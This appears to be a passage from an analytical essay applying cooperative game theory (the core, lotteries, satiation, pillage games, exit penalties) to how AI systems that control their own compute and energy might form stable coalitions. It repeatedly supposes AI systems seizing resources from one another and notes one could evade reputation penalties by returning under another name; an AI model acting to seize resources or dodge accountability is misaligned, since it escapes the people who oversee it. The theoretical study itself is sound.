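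A few experiments involve larger groups. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* introduces a prompting method called Coalition-of-Thought, which made stable groups more common in tests with three kinds of model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests a method also called Coalition-of-Thought and reports stable groupings in 73.2% of cases with 4, 8 or 16 agents, compared with 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. That test counts a grouping as stable if no single agent would rather move to another group. Two agents might still both gain by leaving together, so the figures don't measure how often language-model agents reach a division in the core.

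## How stability changes when utility cannot be transferred

The lack of a currency can make divisions among AI systems either less stable or more stable. It leaves fewer ways to satisfy a coalition that threatens to leave, but it also makes it harder for a coalition to recruit members. Some divisions are stable only because nobody can pay anyone to upset them. Small invented cases with three systems, A, B and C, can illustrate both effects.

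### A joint plan that favours one system

In the first illustration, a system working alone gets nothing, but any two can work together. When A and B do, A gets a utility of 3 and B gets 2. When B and C do, B gets 3 and C gets 2. When C and A do, C gets 3 and A gets 2. All three can also carry out a plan that is worth 8 to A and nothing to B or C, perhaps because it uses the whole pool to prove theorems.

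If a currency can transfer utility one for one, the three systems can divide the joint plan's total of 8 however they like. An equal split is stable because it gives each system 8/3, or about 2.67, so any pair has about 5.33, more than the 5 it could make by leaving.

Without a currency, the three systems can only carry out the joint plan or let one pair work while the third system gets nothing. Some pair blocks each of these options:

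| Utilities of A, B and C | Who blocks | What they get instead |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0) | B and C | B gets 3, C gets 2 |
| (3, 2, 0) | B and C | B gets 3, C gets 2 |
| (0, 3, 2) | C and A | C gets 3, A gets 2 |
| (2, 0, 3) | A and B | A gets 3, B gets 2 |

A would rather work with B than with C, B would rather work with C, and C would rather work with A. Whichever pair forms, the system left out can lure one of its members away, so the core is empty. *Stable allocations in discrete economies* (Echenique, Goel and Lee, 2022) describes the same cycle among three people choosing roommates, and among three people who each own a pair of shoes and want to swap one shoe with somebody else.

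Payments break the cycle here only because the joint plan makes more than any pair does. In an example from *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, one member of each pair gets 2 and the other gets 1, and all three together can do no better than let one pair work, which makes 3 in total. Payments could keep every pair from leaving only if the total were at least 4.5, half of what the three pairs make combined, so the core is empty with payments as well as without them.

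Similar instability can occur in international kidney exchange, where countries pool their patients and donors. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) cites a proof that two countries always have a stable arrangement if they can't pay each other. It also gives an example in which three countries, with seven patient–donor pairs each, have none.

### Paying with chances

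A, B and C can do better by drawing lots. Suppose they carry out the joint plan with probability 1/3, and C and A work together with probability 2/3. Their expected utilities are then (4, 0, 2). B would leave with either of the others, but A would get only 3 with B, and C would get only the 2 it already expects. C would prefer to work with A for certain, but A would then get only 2. All three can't gain at once either, because no option gives a total of more than 8 when C's utility is counted twice, and this lottery already gives 8. The division is therefore in the core.

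Lotteries are an imperfect substitute for money, at least for B. In every stable lottery, A expects at least 3 and C at least 2, so B can expect at most 3/4. With a currency, every stable division would give B between 2 and 3.

*Cores and Competitive Equilibria with Indivisibilities and Lotteries* (Garratt and Qin, 1996) applies the same remedy to an example from Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf (1974). Three traders own three houses each. Any two can trade so that one gets a utility of 2 and the other 1, but the third is then left with 0, and the core is empty. If the traders instead draw lots to decide which pair will trade, with equal chances, each expects a utility of 1. No pair can make both its members better off than this, because one of them would still get only 1.

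Money would not have given these traders a stable outcome, since any pair can make 3 and all three together can make no more than that. It would even make the lottery unstable, because the trader who gets 2 could pay its partner to leave. Garratt and Qin leave open whether lotteries always produce a stable outcome in markets of this kind.

A lottery works only if the parties keep to the result. If the draw selects the joint plan, A gets 8 while B and C get nothing, so B and C would both gain by leaving together. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) uses the term *ex-ante core* for contracts that are stable when the parties judge them before they know the outcome.

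As another example, suppose that three systems have goals with increasing returns, so that x units of compute are worth x² to each. All three can secure 12 units together, and any pair can secure 9. The core would be empty if the goals were linear. With increasing returns, the three can draw lots for all 12 units, which are worth 144 to the winner, so each has an expected utility of 48. A pair that leaves can at best draw lots for its 9 units, which are worth 81, for an expected utility of 40.5 each. The lottery is therefore stable before the draw, but afterwards the two losers can leave and take 4.5 units each.

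A strict threshold can solve this problem. If every system needed at least 10 units to achieve anything, the losers would have no use for the 9 they could secure, and the winner could keep the whole pool without enforcement.

Mollner and Weyl, in *Lottery Equilibrium*, propose lotteries between two levels of wealth as a general remedy for markets with indivisible goods or non-convex preferences. Their result is exact with a continuum of traders and approximate with finitely many. The approximation improves as the market grows, so the result helps least when a few large systems own everything.

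### Systems that have enough

Losing transferability can also create a stable division. Suppose that any two of the three systems can seize a pool of one unit, and that each system's utility equals the amount it holds up to a limit c, beyond which more adds nothing. Without the limit, this would be the game of three people dividing a dollar by majority vote, which has an empty core.

Suppose c is 0.4, A and B have 0.4 each, and C has 0.2. C could gain from a larger share, but it needs a partner, and neither A nor B can gain anything, so nobody blocks this division. The same reasoning works whenever c is at most 1/2, because the pool can then satisfy two systems, and every pair includes at least one satisfied system.

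If c is more than 1/2, the pool can satisfy at most one system. If one is satisfied, the other two can seize its holding and share it. If none is, any two can do the same to a third that holds something. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when c is at most 1/2.

Treating utility as transferable gives a different answer. When c is 0.4, each pair can make 0.8 and all three can make 1. Half the sum of the pairs' totals is 1.2, which is more than 1, so the core should be empty. The same calculation gives an empty core for every c above 1/3. It is wrong for c between 1/3 and 1/2 because it assumes that C could transfer utility to A in return for help. A and C have 0.6 between them and could have 0.8 as a pair, but C would get the whole gain and has nothing else that A wants.

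This game is not balanced either. Each pair can give both its members 0.4, so balance would require the grand coalition to give 0.4 to each of the three, which takes 1.2 units. Scarf's condition therefore fails whenever c is above 1/3 and at most 1/2, although a stable division exists, as in Louis Billera's example with two productive systems.

Kaneko and Wooders describe a majority vote whose outcome is stable only when payments are impossible. Three voters choose between two options. The first option is worth 10 to each of the first two voters and nothing to the third, while the second is worth 15 to the third voter and nothing to the others. Without payments, the first two voters choose the first option, and the third has no way to change their votes. With payments, the third voter can offer the first voter 12 to switch and still keep 3. Both gain, although the total falls from 20 to 15,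 and the core is empty.

Kaneko proved in 1975 that a majority vote with payments has a non-empty core only if the same option gives every possible majority its largest total utility. In that case, the only stable outcome is to choose that option without paying anyone.

### How fragile the satiated case is

The division with c = 0.4 is stable only if A and B refuse to help C when they would neither gain nor lose by it. If A agrees to help, A and C can take 0.4 each and leave B with 0.2. B can then recruit one of them in the same way. For any c above 1/3, every division gives some system less than c, and if indifferent systems are willing to join, that system can always find a partner. The core is then empty for every c above 1/3, as it is with transferable utility.

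Echenique and colleagues call a block *strong* when every member of the coalition gains, and *weak* when at least one gains and none loses. The difference can matter even when people are never indifferent between two different bundles of goods. In one of their examples, two people could both gain from a rearrangement that uses a third person's goods but leaves that person with the same bundle as before. They can block only if the third person agrees to the change despite gaining nothing from it.

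If systems still value energy beyond 0.4 even slightly, the effect is the same as having a helpful partner. Suppose that each unit beyond 0.4 is worth a thousandth as much as a unit below it. C can now offer A a little more than 0.4, and no division is stable. AI systems could easily value energy this way, since a system that keeps adding pumps to protect one forest never quite has enough. But A would gain at most 0.0004 by leaving with C, so even a very small loss from changing partners would keep A from leaving.

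Drawing lots to decide which system gets 0.2 doesn't help. With equal chances, each system expects 1/3, so any two would rather leave before the draw and take 0.4 each for certain. The arrangement would be stable after the draw but is not stable before it, which is the reverse of what happened when compute was worth x².

Garratt and Qin prove that a lottery between two stable divisions can be unstable in a market for houses too. In their example, two traders each want the other's house most. In each of the two stable divisions, one of them gets the other's house and so has no reason to swap. Before a lottery between the two divisions, neither is sure of getting its favourite, so both prefer to swap with each other rather than wait for the draw.

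### Secure ownership and currency

In the example with the limit c, only satiation stops the systems from endlessly seizing resources from one another. If all three always wanted more of every resource in the pool, no division would be stable, because two of them could always take what the third held and share it. This is true however quickly the value of a resource declines, and whether or not the systems have a currency. A lottery for the whole pool would also be unstable, because two systems could leave and each have an even chance of winning instead of one in three.

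By contrast, Scarf's theorem guarantees a stable division without a currency if a coalition can use only what its members own, each system cares only about its own holding, and preferences are convex. So when the systems want more than the pool can supply, secure ownership does more for stability than a currency does. This conclusion comes from applying the theory, and nobody has tested it on AI systems that control their own resources.

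An example from economics supports the point, because the parties have money throughout and only their legal rights change. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) takes this example from Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen. Smoke from two factories raises a laundry's costs. Acting alone, the first factory earns $3,000, the second earns $8,000, and the laundry earns $24,000. The two factories can earn $15,000 together, and the laundry can earn $31,000 with the first factory or $36,000 with the second. All three can earn $40,000 together if both factories close.

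If the factories are liable for the smoke, the laundry can make them stop. They could pay at most $15,000 for permission to continue, but the smoke would cost the laundry $16,000, so the outcome is stable. If the factories are free to pollute, the laundry must pay them to close. A stable division must then give each pair at least what it could earn on its own. Those amounts add up to $82,000 and each party belongs to two pairs, so the three would need at least $41,000 in total. Together they can earn only $40,000, so no division is stable.

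Both sets of rights in this example are clear, so clear rights are not enough for stability. It also matters whether the rights allow one owner to harm another. Secure ownership doesn't guarantee stability either when goods are indivisible, since the three people who couldn't agree on swapping shoes all owned their shoes securely.

Aivazian and Callen were responding to the economist Ronald Coase. The theorem named after him holds that if bargaining is free, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever has the legal rights. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009) compared bargaining games with and without a stable division. When no division was stable, meaning the core was empty, the players made more inefficient agreements and spent more rounds cycling through proposals, especially if property rights were poorly defined.

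Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, found experimentally that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. The two results are compatible if people can usually reach an efficient agreement without clear rights, but need such rights more when no division is stable.

Resources can also help their owners defend themselves. Jordan's *Pillage and property* models a world without law in which any coalition can take what a less powerful one holds, without losing or risking anything. Suppose a coalition's power is its total wealth, and A and B each hold half of everything. C wants part of A's half, but even with B's help, B and C have only as much power as A. A and C likewise have only as much power as B, so the division is stable. Equal thirds are not stable, because any two systems have twice the power of the third.

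The result is different in Jordan and Obadia's *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, where the larger group wins and wealth only decides between groups of equal size. Two systems can then always take from the third, so no division is safe. AI systems' ability to keep resources without a legal system might therefore depend on whether compute and energy help a system defend what it has, or whether the larger group always wins.

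### What happens when no division is stable

An empty core rules out a stable division but doesn't determine what the parties will do instead. They might change partners repeatedly, settle for a smaller coalition, or take a long time to agree.

Coase, in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, worked out what would happen if the factories and the laundry kept changing partners, assuming that the pairs formed in a fixed order and that each split its gain equally. No agreement lasted, but average earnings soon settled at about $4,333 and $9,333 for the factories and $25,333 for the laundry. The total is $39,000, only $1,000 less than the best they could do. The loss can be larger in other cases. In the earlier game where each pair can make 90 credits and all three can make 120, changing partners forever wastes 30 credits each time.

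Coase also pointed out that all three firms would earn more if they divided the $40,000 into $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500. A firm that could foresee the endless changes might therefore decide not to start them. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler formalised a similar idea in 1964 with the *bargaining set*. As Echenique and colleagues explain, it contains the divisions where every objection has a counter-objection.

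An equal split of 40 credits each belongs to this set. If A objects and offers to leave with B, A must keep more than 40 of the pair's 90 credits, so B gets less than 50. C can offer B the same amount and still keep at least 40, which would leave A with nothing. A system that thinks one step ahead might therefore accept 40, even though it could briefly get more.

Other parts of the theory predict a smaller coalition. *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) studies companies that draw on a shared resource. When the core is empty, the only arrangements that are stable by the paper's definition are those where one company stays out and all the others cooperate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set gives a similar answer when three people divide a dollar by majority vote. One stable set consists of the three divisions where two people get half each. In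 any other division, at least two people have less than half, and they would both gain by splitting the dollar equally between them. The set doesn't determine which two people share the dollar.

Binding agreements can end the cycle. Guzzini and Palestrini credit this observation to Peter Bernholz, who assumed that nobody could leave a contract without the consent of everyone who signed it. Suppose A and B sign a contract for 45 credits each. C can no longer lure one of them away, but it can invite both into a new agreement. The three make 30 credits more than the pair, so they could take 55, 55 and 10. This agreement lasts if all three sign it, but C gets much less than if it had found a partner first. When the core is empty, binding agreements might therefore make the systems rush to sign.

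None of these outcomes requires the parties to fight. Conflict is more likely when leaving a coalition means seizing what someone else holds, because each change of partners then involves another seizure. But the core shows only that some coalition could gain if it lost nothing in the seizure. If fighting would destroy much of what the winners would take, they may prefer to keep the existing division.

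### How much it costs to leave

A division that some coalition could improve on may still last if leaving is expensive. The *ε-core*, which Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1966, contains the divisions that no coalition could improve on by more than some amount ε. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) interprets ε as the "overhead" of leaving. If each pair can make 90 credits and the three split 120 equally, a pair gets 80 and could gain 10 by leaving. A cost of 10 credits is therefore enough to keep it from leaving. With a smaller cost, no division would be stable.

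The same game would become stable if each departing system paid 5 credits, or if an outsider added 15 credits to the pool on condition that all three stayed together. The subsidy is three times the individual payment because, as *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) explains, finding the smallest cost per member and finding the smallest subsidy are equivalent problems.

The penalty needed to deter pairs from leaving varies greatly between games. For the laundry and the factories, about $667 per departing pair would be enough, less than 2% of their joint earnings. When any two systems can seize the whole pool and their goals are linear, a pair that holds two thirds of it can always take the rest, so the penalty would have to be a third of the pool. Small penalties could therefore stabilise many divisions among systems that own their resources, but would do little to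 stop systems that can take everything.

Coase suggested that the firms could write penalties into their contract. A factory that reopened would pay the laundry $10,000, and if the laundry made a separate deal with one factory, it would pay the other $20,000. Nobody would then gain by breaking the agreement. But the penalties would apply only after the firms had signed, and any two of them might still prefer to sign with each other first.

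Negotiation costs, as distinct from the cost of leaving, can make instability worse. Aivazian and Callen considered negotiation costs that rise faster than the number of parties. If an agreement between x parties costs x², for example, a pair's agreement costs 4 and an agreement among all three parties costs 9. Half of the three pairs' combined total then falls by 6, but the grand coalition's total falls by 9, so a stable division is harder to reach. Guzzini and Palestrini show that a cost proportional to the number of parties makes no difference, and that a fixed cost per agreement helps slightly.

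Guzzini and Palestrini also suppose that each time a party breaks an agreement, it has a harder time persuading the next partner that it is reliable. If this penalty is large enough, an agreement among all three parties lasts once they reach it, although they may never reach it. The penalty would deter an AI system less if the system could return under another name.

A long relationship can similarly keep parties cooperating. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012) gives an example in which the core is empty in every period, but a sequence of divisions over time is stable. A coalition that left would do better at first, but what it could make on its own would then fall quickly, so its members stay and accept less than they could get immediately by leaving.

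Without a currency, the members of a departing coalition can't split a single penalty for leaving. Martínez Mori and Toriello suggest subtracting ε from each departing member's utility, but because the utilities have no common unit, a loss of 1 may be trivial to one system and serious to another. In the example where the joint plan gives A everything, a penalty of 1 for each departing system is enough to keep any pair together, because one of the two systems that might leave to form a new pair would gain only 1. Stopping B and C from abandoning the joint plan would take a penalty of 2. A penalty between 1 and 2 would therefore protect an arrangement that produces 5 in total and leaves one system with nothing, but not the joint plan, which produces 8.
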